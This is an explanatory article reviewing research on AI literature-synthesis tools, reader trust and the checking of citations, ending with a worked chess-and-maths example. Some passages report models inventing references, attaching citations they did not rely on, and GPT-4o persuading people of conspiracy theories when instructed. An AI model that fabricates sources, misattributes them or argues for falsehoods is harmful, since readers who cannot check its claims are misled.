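The results differ mainly because the evaluations reward different things. Experts liked OpenScholar's answers for their breadth, while SciConBench lowers an answer's score for facts that the expert review doesn't contain. An answer that adds ten true and relevant points to an expert's conclusion could therefore please OpenScholar's experts and score poorly on SciConBench. In the plume study, Claude Code cited 79 of the 102 articles, including all 18 substantial ones. Reviewer A liked the result best, although the researchers object that citing nearly everything avoids the judgement a review requires.

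The expert work also differed. OpenScholar was compared with answers that one person wrote in an hour, while SciConBench used team reviews that may take years. Many of OpenScholar's questions asked for an overview, such as the ways to cool a tiny levitated particle, which an answer can cover well by listing methods. Most of SciConBench's questions asked whether a treatment works, which requires weighing trials against one another. An AI system could be good at the first task and poor at the second.

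DR Tulu's results fit this explanation. Ai2 describes it as an extension of the OpenScholar approach that searches in several steps, and it had the lowest SciConBench scores of any system in the original test. It is a different system built on a small model, so this doesn't prove that OpenScholar would have done badly too. A better test would have experts choose between AI and human answers, then score the same AI answers against a systematic review. Until someone runs that test, OpenScholar's 70 per cent is best read as evidence that experts find such answers useful, and SciConBench's 0.411 as evidence that the answers are a poor substitute for the reviewers' conclusions.

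### Errors in the experts' work

These comparisons use expert reviews as the standard, but expert reviews contain errors too. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues (2019) examined the searches behind 137 systematic reviews and found that 92.7 per cent had at least one error and 78.1 per cent had an error that could cause the search to miss relevant studies. An AI answer that includes a relevant study the expert review missed may be better than the review that researchers use to grade it.

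Reviews can also be out of date, but this may not distort SciConBench much, because its test questions came from recent reviews. Jung and colleagues also cite research showing that a review's conclusions seldom change when reviewers update it. An outdated review is a bigger problem for a reader whose question depends on a trial published last month.

Reviewers may also have a financial interest in the result. In a 2006 paper in the *BMJ*, Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche compared Cochrane reviews with industry-supported meta-analyses of the same drugs. The average estimated effects were similar, but all seven industry-supported papers that reached a conclusion recommended the drug without reservations, while none of the matching Cochrane reviews did. An AI system that searches the web may find either kind of review, and its answer could depend on which it uses.

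Reputation can influence reviewers too. In the plume study, Schultz graded syntheses of a literature he had already reviewed. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge this and report the two sets of scores separately.

Experts also find it hard to check an AI report. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. The specialists posed questions in their own fields, AI agents wrote reports on them, and the specialists then judged whether individual claims were true. Some of the claims were hidden tests, with four false ones for every true one. The researchers had made the false ones by introducing an error, such as dropping a qualifier or reversing cause and effect. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

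Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 80 per cent, assuming that any form of rejection of a false claim counted as correct. On the same assumption, the specialists accepted between 24 and 49 per cent of the false claims, depending on how many of the true ones they judged correctly.

The researchers then had increasingly capable AI agents challenge the labels with evidence, and the specialists decided which side was right. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the test claims was 90.9 per cent. Some of that gain may come from spending more time on the same claims, but the result suggests that specialists are better at judging a dispute than at spotting an error unaided. It is also another reason to doubt that five minutes was enough to judge the accuracy of OpenScholar's answers.

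### Systems that automate each step

The strongest claims that AI can match human reviewers concern systems that follow the procedure of a systematic review. The best known is otto-SR, which redid 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. In the first version of their preprint, from June 2025, its developers reported that it kept 96.7 per cent of eligible studies during screening, compared with 81.7 per cent for the usual method with two human reviewers. At those rates, if 50 of the studies in a search were eligible, otto-SR would wrongly discard about two and the humans about nine. The developers also reported that it extracted data with 93.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.7 per cent for humans.

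In the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR typically found two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. The new calculations made the result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one. As with the vitamin D result, a change in significance may matter less than it seems.

These results are compatible with the low SciConBench scores because the systems do different tasks. In otto-SR, people supply the search results and the rules for including studies. Language models then screen the studies and extract the numbers, and ordinary statistical methods produce the average. Most failures in the SciConBench records occurred when the model put its conclusion into words, which a pooled estimate largely avoids. Giving the model a narrow task also worked well in a simpler project. Al Kalbani and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo answered eight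 set questions about meteorology papers with 86 to 98 per cent accuracy.

There are good reasons for caution about these claims. People checked otto-SR's output before the pooling, so the revised results are not the work of AI alone. Designing a good search and sensible inclusion rules also takes expertise that a member of the public typing in a question doesn't have. Lieberum and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 studies of language models in systematic reviews of health research. The original researchers called the models promising in 54 per cent of the studies, were neutral in 24 per cent and considered them unpromising in 22 per cent. Lieberum's team concluded that the models were not yet ready for use. Most of those models are now old, but the newer ones tested on SciConBench still left out more than half of the experts' conclusions.

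## What readers without expertise do with the answer

A faithful AI answer helps a non-specialist only if it leaves them with a better-founded belief. Suppose someone asks whether vitamin D prevents colds, and the tool reports the 2025 meta-analysis correctly. Researchers can then measure four things about this person. Comprehension is whether they can restate the answer, for example that any benefit probably reaches fewer than two people in a hundred. Accuracy of belief is whether their resulting belief is true, since a reader can understand an answer and reject it. The reader's calibration is whether they are as sure as the evidence allows. The fourth is what they do later, such as whether they buy the pills or how they judge the next headline about supplements.

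Trials of AI tools often measure how users feel, which is easier than measuring how well they judge claims. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent for planning a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared, satisfied and confident about what to ask. Those are sensible goals for an appointment, but a misleading answer could produce the same feelings.

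### Understanding a summary

Readers tend to like AI summaries. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o's summaries of 18 Cochrane reviews with the published plain-language summaries. Eleven laypeople and two Cochrane editors, who were also co-authors of the study, rated the texts without knowing who had written them. The median readability score was 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT's summaries and 8 for the human ones. The assessors considered 64 per cent of ChatGPT's summaries good enough to publish, against 36 per cent of the human ones. The editors also judged that ChatGPT more often described the limitations of the evidence adequately (64 against 36 per cent), which matters to a reader deciding how confident to be. But the team had refined its prompt at length because early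 versions led ChatGPT to invent or omit content, so an ordinary request might produce worse summaries.

That trial did not test readers' understanding, and ratings are a poor guide to it. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which readers rated human and AI summaries about equally but understood the human ones better.

Chan's team tested comprehension directly, using a more interactive kind of AI help. Fifty adults without medical training each worked through six Cochrane reviews. They read expert-written summaries of three, and for the other three they put at least three questions to a chatbot built on GPT-5.2, then read a new summary tailored to those questions. They understood more in the AI condition. However, they always read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped, and asking questions gave them extra time with the material. The comprehension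 questions also left out methodological details, so a reader could have done well without learning how far to trust the trials. Laypeople also take general statements more broadly than researchers do, so they can understand a summary and still overestimate how widely its findings apply.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers can tell when a model is likely to be wrong. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually accompanied by its explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see and which was calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers.

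When one answer was right and another wrong, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers given the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and people used to better answers would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

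On the multiple-choice questions, the non-expert participants then gave their own answers. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time and were about as accurate as the model. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51 per cent of the time and the model 52 per cent; with Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 45 and 47 per cent. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

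Those models are old, but a much larger experiment gave a similar result. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the incorrect ones 3.63. They were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, whether or not those answers were right. In real life, some of them would presumably have looked up the dose.

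People may learn from experience which tools deserve trust, but perhaps only if they find out whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants came to accept the reliable model's advice 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable model's 21 per cent. When the researchers didn't reveal the answers, the figures were 38 and 48 per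 cent, so participants were no less likely to accept the unreliable model's advice.

Readers can rarely use their own experience to check an answer about a contested claim. Someone who takes vitamin D all winter and catches one cold has learned nothing about whether the answer was right. Jones and colleagues also found that people's trust in the model started high and fell only when they saw it make mistakes. In their last experiment, participants accepted a language model's advice 83 per cent of the time and another person's advice 65 per cent of the time.

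Readers can also trust AI too little. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who thought a question was difficult for a chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was correct. Telling the public to be more suspicious of AI would therefore prevent some errors but also lead people to reject more correct answers.

### Citations, hedges and length

Even bad citations make people trust an answer more. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), researchers built a website that answered visitors' questions with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were taken at random from earlier queries. Citations raised trust even when they were random. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran a large randomised experiment with a representative sample of the American population and found that links raised trust even when they were wrong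 or invented.

Few people open the sources an AI answer links to. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* describes an experiment in which about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about one in four clicked on a link. But in a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95 per cent said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. These findings are compatible if people check rarely, or only when the stakes are high. Visitors to one question-answering site who opened citations trusted the answers less, but they may have opened them because they were already suspicious.

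Readers respond to hedged wording. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose in that order. The researchers then simulated matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to agree. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording this way depends on the model's internal confidence being informative, which it may not be for a contested claim.

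Other ways of showing uncertainty work less well. Li and Aral highlighted text to show how confident the AI was, and people trusted the answer less whether the confidence was high or low. Warren and colleagues tried labels, percentages and coloured bubbles, and all had small effects. Trust was lowest with percentages. Interviews with eight users suggest that this is because people interpret percentages differently. Some took "85 per cent confidence" to be the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was right, and others how much of it came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had double-checked. General disclaimers may do even less. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study with 378 ratings, trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 and stayed high whichever disclaimer people saw.

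Longer explanations can make readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, readers were more confident after long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than after short ones (34 words). Yet readers of the long versions ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who saw just the answer and a hedge. A deep research report of several thousand words may gain the same undeserved trust, though the study didn't test anything that long.

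### Showing both sides

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied more contested science in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time.

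People's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after they heard two advisers, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after they heard only one. People who heard two advisers were also better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for those who heard one (lower is better). Those who heard one adviser did worse than if they had always answered 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. People who heard two were still overconfident, especially when they said they were more than 80 per cent sure.

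This comparison is unkind to the single adviser, because real tools aren't wrong half the time. The published results allow a correction. When the adviser argued for the truth, 84 per cent of judgements ended up right, and when it argued for the falsehood, 37 per cent did. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that is right a share r of the time, their accuracy would be

0.84 × r + 0.37 × (1 − r)

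An adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time would bring them to 79 per cent, well above the result with two advisers. The two methods do equally well when r is about 0.70. A plain answer from a good tool therefore probably serves readers better than a staged disagreement when the question is well settled, but it may not when the question is contested. The models tested on MedEvidence were least reliable when few of the individual studies pointed to the right answer, and a second adviser can help most with such questions.

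A debate gives each side equal time, so a reader may conclude that the evidence is evenly split when it's lopsided. Measuring accuracy on true-or-false claims can't detect this mistake.

### Changing a belief that someone already holds

Many people already have a firm opinion on the question, and the best evidence on whether AI can change it concerns conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a theory they believed and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. A model then argued against the theory with evidence chosen to address their reasons for believing it. In the second of two experiments, which used GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23 per cent of those who discussed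 their theory ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who discussed an unrelated topic.

The first experiment removed features of the conversation one at a time to see which mattered. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, and halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. Telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments cut the average reduction from 10.9 points to 3.8. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so smaller effects may have been missed. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79 per cent of the effect of a whole conversation.

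This is encouraging for literature tools, which mostly produce a single message full of facts. The halved replies still contained about two thirds as many factual claims as the full ones, which may be why they worked as well. Trust in AI helped, but even people with low trust moved by about 11 points in pooled data from this experiment and two earlier ones.

AI can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue either for or against it. With the model's usual safeguards in place, belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. People rated the misleading arguments as stronger and more informative than the honest ones. For those who had been misled, a second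 conversation correcting the false claims brought belief below where it had started.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11.0. The share of plainly false claims in the misleading conversations dropped from 23 to 6 per cent. Belief still rose, which suggests that a model can mislead people with a selection of mostly true statements, as a one-sided literature search can. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

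Ordinary literature tools aren't instructed to mislead, so these results are weak evidence of how often they do. The results do show that readers are not good at spotting misleading answers. Conspiracy theories are also an easier case than most contested claims, because nearly all the evidence is on one side and a model that reports it accurately will move people toward the correct view. On vitamin D, many readers should change their view only slightly, from "it works" to "it may help slightly", and nobody has tested whether AI can produce that change without making them too skeptical.

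### After the tool is gone

Beliefs formed with AI help may not last, and the help may not teach people to judge new claims. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) had 961 Americans judge claims on politics, international affairs and public health, then tested them again about ten days later without any tool. One group read an AI verdict with its sources. Another explored evidence the AI had gathered and reached its own conclusion. A third did its own search, and the fourth read unrelated news. The table shows the percentage of claims each group judged correctly.

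| Group | Straight afterwards | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict | 84.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| AI-gathered evidence | 83.5 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Own search | 73.2 | – | 77.1 |
| Unrelated news | 59.1 | 49.3 | 61.4 |

Both AI groups began about 25 points ahead of the people who had read unrelated news. After ten days, they were eight or nine points ahead on the same claims and did no better than the news readers on new ones. Letting people reach their own verdict did not change these results.

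The people who searched for themselves seem to have learned a lasting skill, but that result is unreliable. Churina's team recruited them later instead of assigning them at random alongside the others. Fewer than half came back for the second test, compared with 67 to 75 per cent of the other groups. Those who returned scored higher without any tool than the whole group had scored with the web, so they were probably keener or more able already. The comparison among the other three groups is more reliable because their members were assigned at random.

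Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned more than 10,000 people in seven experiments to research a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, with either ChatGPT or Google. According to Science News Explores, people who used ChatGPT gained shallower knowledge, even when both tools gave them the same facts. Participants then wrote advice for a friend. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

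Deeper knowledge isn't necessarily more accurate, though. A person who knows only that vitamin D probably does little for colds is better informed than one who has read ten enthusiastic web pages about it. Results from education are also more favourable to language models. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025 that link their use to moderate or large gains in achievement, but students usually have a teacher and an exam to make them do some of the work themselves. Outside the classroom, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used language models explored more of the web. The data come from ordinary browsing, so it may just be that curious people do both.

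What readers do after getting an answer is the least studied outcome. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts, and found that honest conversations improved the posts a lot while misleading ones made them only slightly worse. One obstacle to using an answer for a personal decision is that the tool may have too little information about the person. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people brought their own health questions to an ordinary chatbot, and 90 per cent of its first replies contained no questions for them. Whether vitamin D is worth taking depends partly on age and diet, and a reader may not know to mention either.

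### Compared with what?

People disagree about whether AI answers are good for the public mostly because they compare the answers with different alternatives. AI answers leave out information and overstate certainty compared with a Cochrane review, but few people with a question about colds would have read one. Without AI, they would have seen a headline, skimmed the top search results, asked a friend or, in many cases, done nothing.

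In the Althea experiment, people with AI help judged more claims correctly straight after the task than people who searched for themselves or did no checking. Several of the eight people Churina's team interviewed gave up searching within five minutes, and the team cites research in which searching online made people more likely to believe false claims. Even a mediocre AI answer draws on several studies, while a headline usually reports one. AI can also respond to a person's own reasons for believing something, as it did in the work on conspiracy theories. But none of these experiments compared AI answers with real headlines or a social media feed, so the advantage over those is a reasonable guess.

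Critics can point out that readers do little to catch a tool's errors. Readers barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, are reassured by citations even when these are random, and without feedback go on trusting a tool that is always wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when people started with the right view and a single adviser argued against it, only 49 per cent still held that view at the end. A poor headline might persuade fewer people, because their objections go unanswered. The worst errors will also tend to fall on contested claims, where tools most often turn weak evidence into firm statements. However, Li and Aral found that people, on average, trust AI search less than ordinary search.

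Both sides can be right about the same tool. Suppose an undecided reader, who would put a claim at 50 per cent, reads an AI answer and becomes 90 per cent sure of whatever it says. Their Brier score was 0.25. It is now 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it's wrong, so for a tool that is right a share r of the time, the expected score is

0.01 × r + 0.81 × (1 − r)

This is better than 0.25 only if r is above 0.70. With a tool that is right 60 per cent of the time, more readers favour the correct answer than would by guessing, which supporters can call a benefit. But the readers' average score gets worse, as it did for the overconfident system in the earlier example, and this is the false confidence critics fear. If the tool's tone had left the same readers only 60 per cent sure, their average score would have improved slightly. A tool's benefit therefore depends heavily on how strongly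 it words the answers it is least likely to get right.

Rahman and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a direct test on contested science, but the claims it used were contested only by the public. Each had a settled answer, so the ideal reader would have ended up certain. For a claim like the one about vitamin D, the ideal reader would end up moderately confident of a small effect. None of the experiments described here checked whether readers' confidence matched the certainty that mixed evidence justified.

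Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take questions from systematic reviews too new for the tools to have found, and randomly give lay readers an AI answer, a news story, ordinary search results or the reviewers' own plain-language summary. They could ask each reader how likely it is that the treatment helps at all, and how likely it is that it helps enough to matter, and compare the replies with the reviewers' estimate and GRADE rating. Asking again a month later would show whether readers had retained anything.

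## Checking an AI answer without expertise

Citations are the part of an AI answer that anyone can check. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, divides this check into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A list of links shows, at most, that the sources exist.

Suppose an AI answer says "Chess lessons raise children's maths scores" and cites a paper. The paper may not exist. It may exist but compare adult chess players with other adults, which doesn't support the sentence. Or it may be a meta-analysis that reports exactly this result but relies on weak studies. A reader can usually detect an invented paper in a minute and an irrelevant one in ten minutes. The weak meta-analysis is much harder to detect because its text agrees with the answer.

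### Invented and garbled references

Early chatbots often invented references. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) asked three of them to find the studies for systematic reviews of shoulder injuries. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6 per cent of its references, GPT-4 28.6 per cent, and Google's Bard 91.4 per cent.

Three tests from 2026 show how much this has changed. Seifi and Seyfi turned off web search in three chatbots and asked each for 100 recent papers on intensive care for brain conditions (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). Bernstein, Bol and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for the evidence behind treatments for bones and joints, and let it decide when to search (*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 2026). Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 reviews of heart research with search turned on (preprint, described in Yesil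 Science's *AI models fail at medical citations*, 2026).

| Test | Model | Search | References | Invented | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 100 | 8% | 23% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3 | Off | 100 | 27% | 69% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Grok-4 | Off | 100 | 50% | 73% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Optional | 2,736 | 7% | 51% |
| Shin and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash | On | 8,050 | about 0.1% | 12%, 29%, 30% |

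The 0.1 per cent is an estimate. Yesil Science reports that invented references made up 0.6 per cent of the errors, which is about one in 700 of all references if the three models supplied similar numbers. Search probably explains much of the difference between the tests, but the models, topics and definitions also differed. Bernstein and colleagues counted a reference as invented if PubMed, the main index of medical papers, didn't list it, so some of the references they counted may be real papers. None of the tests included the newest models.

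Most of the remaining errors are garbled details. ChatGPT-5 sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies or got a digit wrong in a PubMed identifier, the number used to look up a paper. People make such mistakes too. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. So a wrong page number is little reason to distrust an answer.

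In Shin and colleagues' test, 77 per cent of the errors were identifiers that led to a completely different article. The intended paper may still exist and support the sentence, so this problem is different from citing a real paper for a claim it never made, which is how Yesil Science describes these errors. A reader who lands on the wrong article can search for the title before giving up on the reference.

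A missing identifier is a mild warning sign. By Seifi and Seyfi's figures, about 45 per cent of the references without an identifier were invented, compared with 20 per cent of those with one. Checking where an identifier leads is a much better test, because only 3 of the 85 invented references had an identifier that led to a matching publication.

Finding a title in another paper's reference list is weak evidence that the paper exists, because some published papers now contain invented references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause, but the researchers also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and changes in which journals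 PubMed covers. To be sure that a paper exists, a reader needs to find its page on the journal's website or in an index such as PubMed.

### Real sources that don't support the sentence

In 2025 Wu and colleagues checked how well the sources cited in chatbots' medical answers supported those answers. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support.

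The first figure sounds worse than it is because a single unsupported statement counts against a whole response, as with the contradictions in OpenEvidence's long answers. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether to check a particular sentence. An unsupported statement may still be true, since the model may have learned it elsewhere.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and there is no equally direct figure for the newest models. The closest evidence is the test by Singha Roy and colleagues, in which even the best system in 2026 drew materially misleading conclusions from its cited documents about a quarter of the time. Tools that search now rarely invent references, but they still often produce unsupported sentences.

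### Why a citation may not be where the sentence came from

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can cite a source it did not use to write the sentence. They call a citation correct if the source supports the sentence, and faithful if the model relied on that source. A model that can already produce an answer from its training can write it first and then attach whichever passage looks closest. The citation may then be correct without being faithful, although a reader naturally assumes that the model read the source before writing the sentence.

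Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, cites the passages it relies on. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages and ended each sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, added them to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. The originally cited passage stayed in place, so a model that cites what it relied on should keep citing it.

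In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of an episode of a Batman TV series. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, which was unrelated to the film.

The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of sentences on three question sets about Wikipedia articles, and 3 per cent on a set about other web pages. Three search agents built from the same model did no better, although their developers had trained them with rewards for correct answers. This comparison could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

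These rates show how easily a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. But they come from altered text, so they don't measure how often a model cites a passage it didn't use when the text is unaltered. Larger models may also behave differently.

If the attached source really does support the sentence, the reader loses little. The bigger risk is that the answer's overall conclusion is wrong. A model that starts from "chess helps with maths" and then looks for passages with similar wording will find sources that agree, whatever the rest of the evidence shows. As with a one-sided search, opening those sources won't reveal the problem, so the reader also has to look for evidence the answer didn't cite.

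### Software that checks claims

Developers are automating parts of this checking. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that breaks an answer into single facts and checks each against source documents. This is more demanding than checking the answer as a whole, which can miss one false sentence in a mostly accurate paragraph.

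AI has checked references well in early tests. Shin and colleagues ran an AI checker on 270 references that experts had already examined. It caught 60 of the 62 problematic references, including all the invented and misattributed ones, and wrongly flagged about 3 of the other 208. All the references were about heart research, so the checker might do worse in fields without an index as good as PubMed.

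*Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, an April 2026 preprint, reports that adding a similar check-and-repair step to an AI research system raised its citation integrity score from 40.0 to 90.9. When the researchers had a single model grade six systems, it ranked this one last, while their own more elaborate scoring ranked it first. Their scoring rewards the kind of accuracy that the repair step improves, so its ranking isn't independent. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to judge a report by asking a chatbot to score it.

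A reader without special software can do something similar by giving a model the full text of a source and one sentence from the answer, then asking it to copy out the passage that supports the sentence. Searching the document for that passage takes seconds and shows whether the model made it up. The reader still has to judge whether the passage supports the sentence, because models often accept overstated claims as fully supported. Checks of this kind can't reveal important studies that the answer left out.

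### A procedure for readers

The steps below for finding serious mistakes are ordered from quickest to slowest. The times are rough guesses, and the whole procedure takes about an hour.

| Step | What it catches | Rough cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim | An answer to a different question | 3 minutes | Any problem with the evidence |
| 2. Look for a recent systematic review | An answer built on a few selected studies | 10 minutes | Weak studies in the review and newer ones outside it |
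| 3. Ask for the best evidence on each side | One-sided selection | 2 minutes | Studies the tool can't find |
| 4. Open the three sources that carry the conclusion | Invented, mismatched and unsupportive sources | 20 minutes | Studies the answer didn't cite |
| 5. Check the population, comparison and effect size | Overgeneralisation and trivial effects | 10 minutes | Flaws the paper doesn't report |
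| 6. Ask again with the opposite wording and in a second tool | Answers that depend on wording or luck | 10 minutes | Errors that both tools share |
| 7. Write down a confidence and what would change it | Vague or growing certainty | 2 minutes | A bad judgement at an earlier step |

Nobody has tested whether people who follow this procedure become better calibrated. Each step targets a problem that researchers have measured, but lay readers may carry out some steps badly.

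The reader restates the claim by filling in the four PICO parts (population, intervention, comparison and outcome), then looks for a systematic review, because experts may already have done most of the checking. For health questions, the Cochrane Library is a good place to look. For other subjects, a reader can search for the topic together with "systematic review" or "meta-analysis". How current a review is depends on when the reviewers last searched for studies, which may be a year or more before publication.

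For the third step, a reader could ask, "What is the strongest study that found a benefit, what is the strongest that found none, and why might they differ?" Asking why they differ guards against the false balance that a staged debate can create.

The three sources to open are the ones the conclusion depends on most, such as the study behind the main number. Checking three at random is much less informative. If 30 per cent of an answer's citations were bad, three random checks would all come back clean about a third of the time. Even if 63 per cent were bad, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time, so three clean checks can't rule out a high share of bad citations. If a source is behind a paywall, its abstract may be enough to check the claim, and authors often post free copies. Otherwise the reader should treat that source as unchecked.

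Checking a second tool helps somewhat. In the Spanish plume test, four more tools added only 15 articles to the best tool's 42. Disagreement between tools is also a reason to be less confident in an answer. Al Kalbani and colleagues also found that the tools together retrieved 78 per cent of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48 per cent of those from 1995 to 2019. If every source in an answer is from the last few years, it makes sense to ask for older studies.

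Few questions deserve an hour. Someone with ten minutes will probably learn most by looking for a systematic review and reading its conclusion.

### Do chess lessons improve school results?

Many schools teach chess partly in the hope that it will help children with other subjects. "Chess lessons improve school results" is vague, so the first step is to turn it into a specific question: do primary school children who have chess lessons for a year score higher in maths than similar children who have their usual lessons instead?

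Tay put a similar question to Consensus, asking whether chess training causally improves children's academic performance. The Consensus Meter showed 41 per cent of papers as "yes", 12 per cent as "possibly", 24 per cent as "mixed" and 24 per cent as "no". Those percentages fit 17 papers, with seven in favour and four against. None of the "yes" papers was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, but a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that chess probably helps.

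#### The meta-analysis

A search for a review turns up *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, in which Sala and Gobet (2016) pooled 24 studies with 5,221 young people. Those who learned chess did better overall by 0.34 standard deviations. The gain was 0.38 in maths (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.53) and 0.25 in reading. The maths gain would move an average child from the 50th to about the 65th percentile of the class.

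An AI answer could report all this accurately, with a working link to a real meta-analysis, and still leave its reader far too confident. The problem is what the chess players were compared with, which a citation check would not catch.

#### The control group

In most of the studies, the comparison group carried on as normal, which researchers call a passive control group. Children who get chess lessons also get a new activity, and they or their teachers may expect it to make them cleverer. The excitement or the expectations could raise test scores for a while even if chess had no effect. An active control group does a different new activity, such as learning draughts, so that both groups get the excitement and the expectations.

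In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) compared the two designs across three kinds of training that people hope will improve children's general abilities. The table shows the average gain in standard deviations.

| Training | Against passive control groups | Against active control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory exercises | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Chess | 0.34 (all studies) | 0.10 (one study) |

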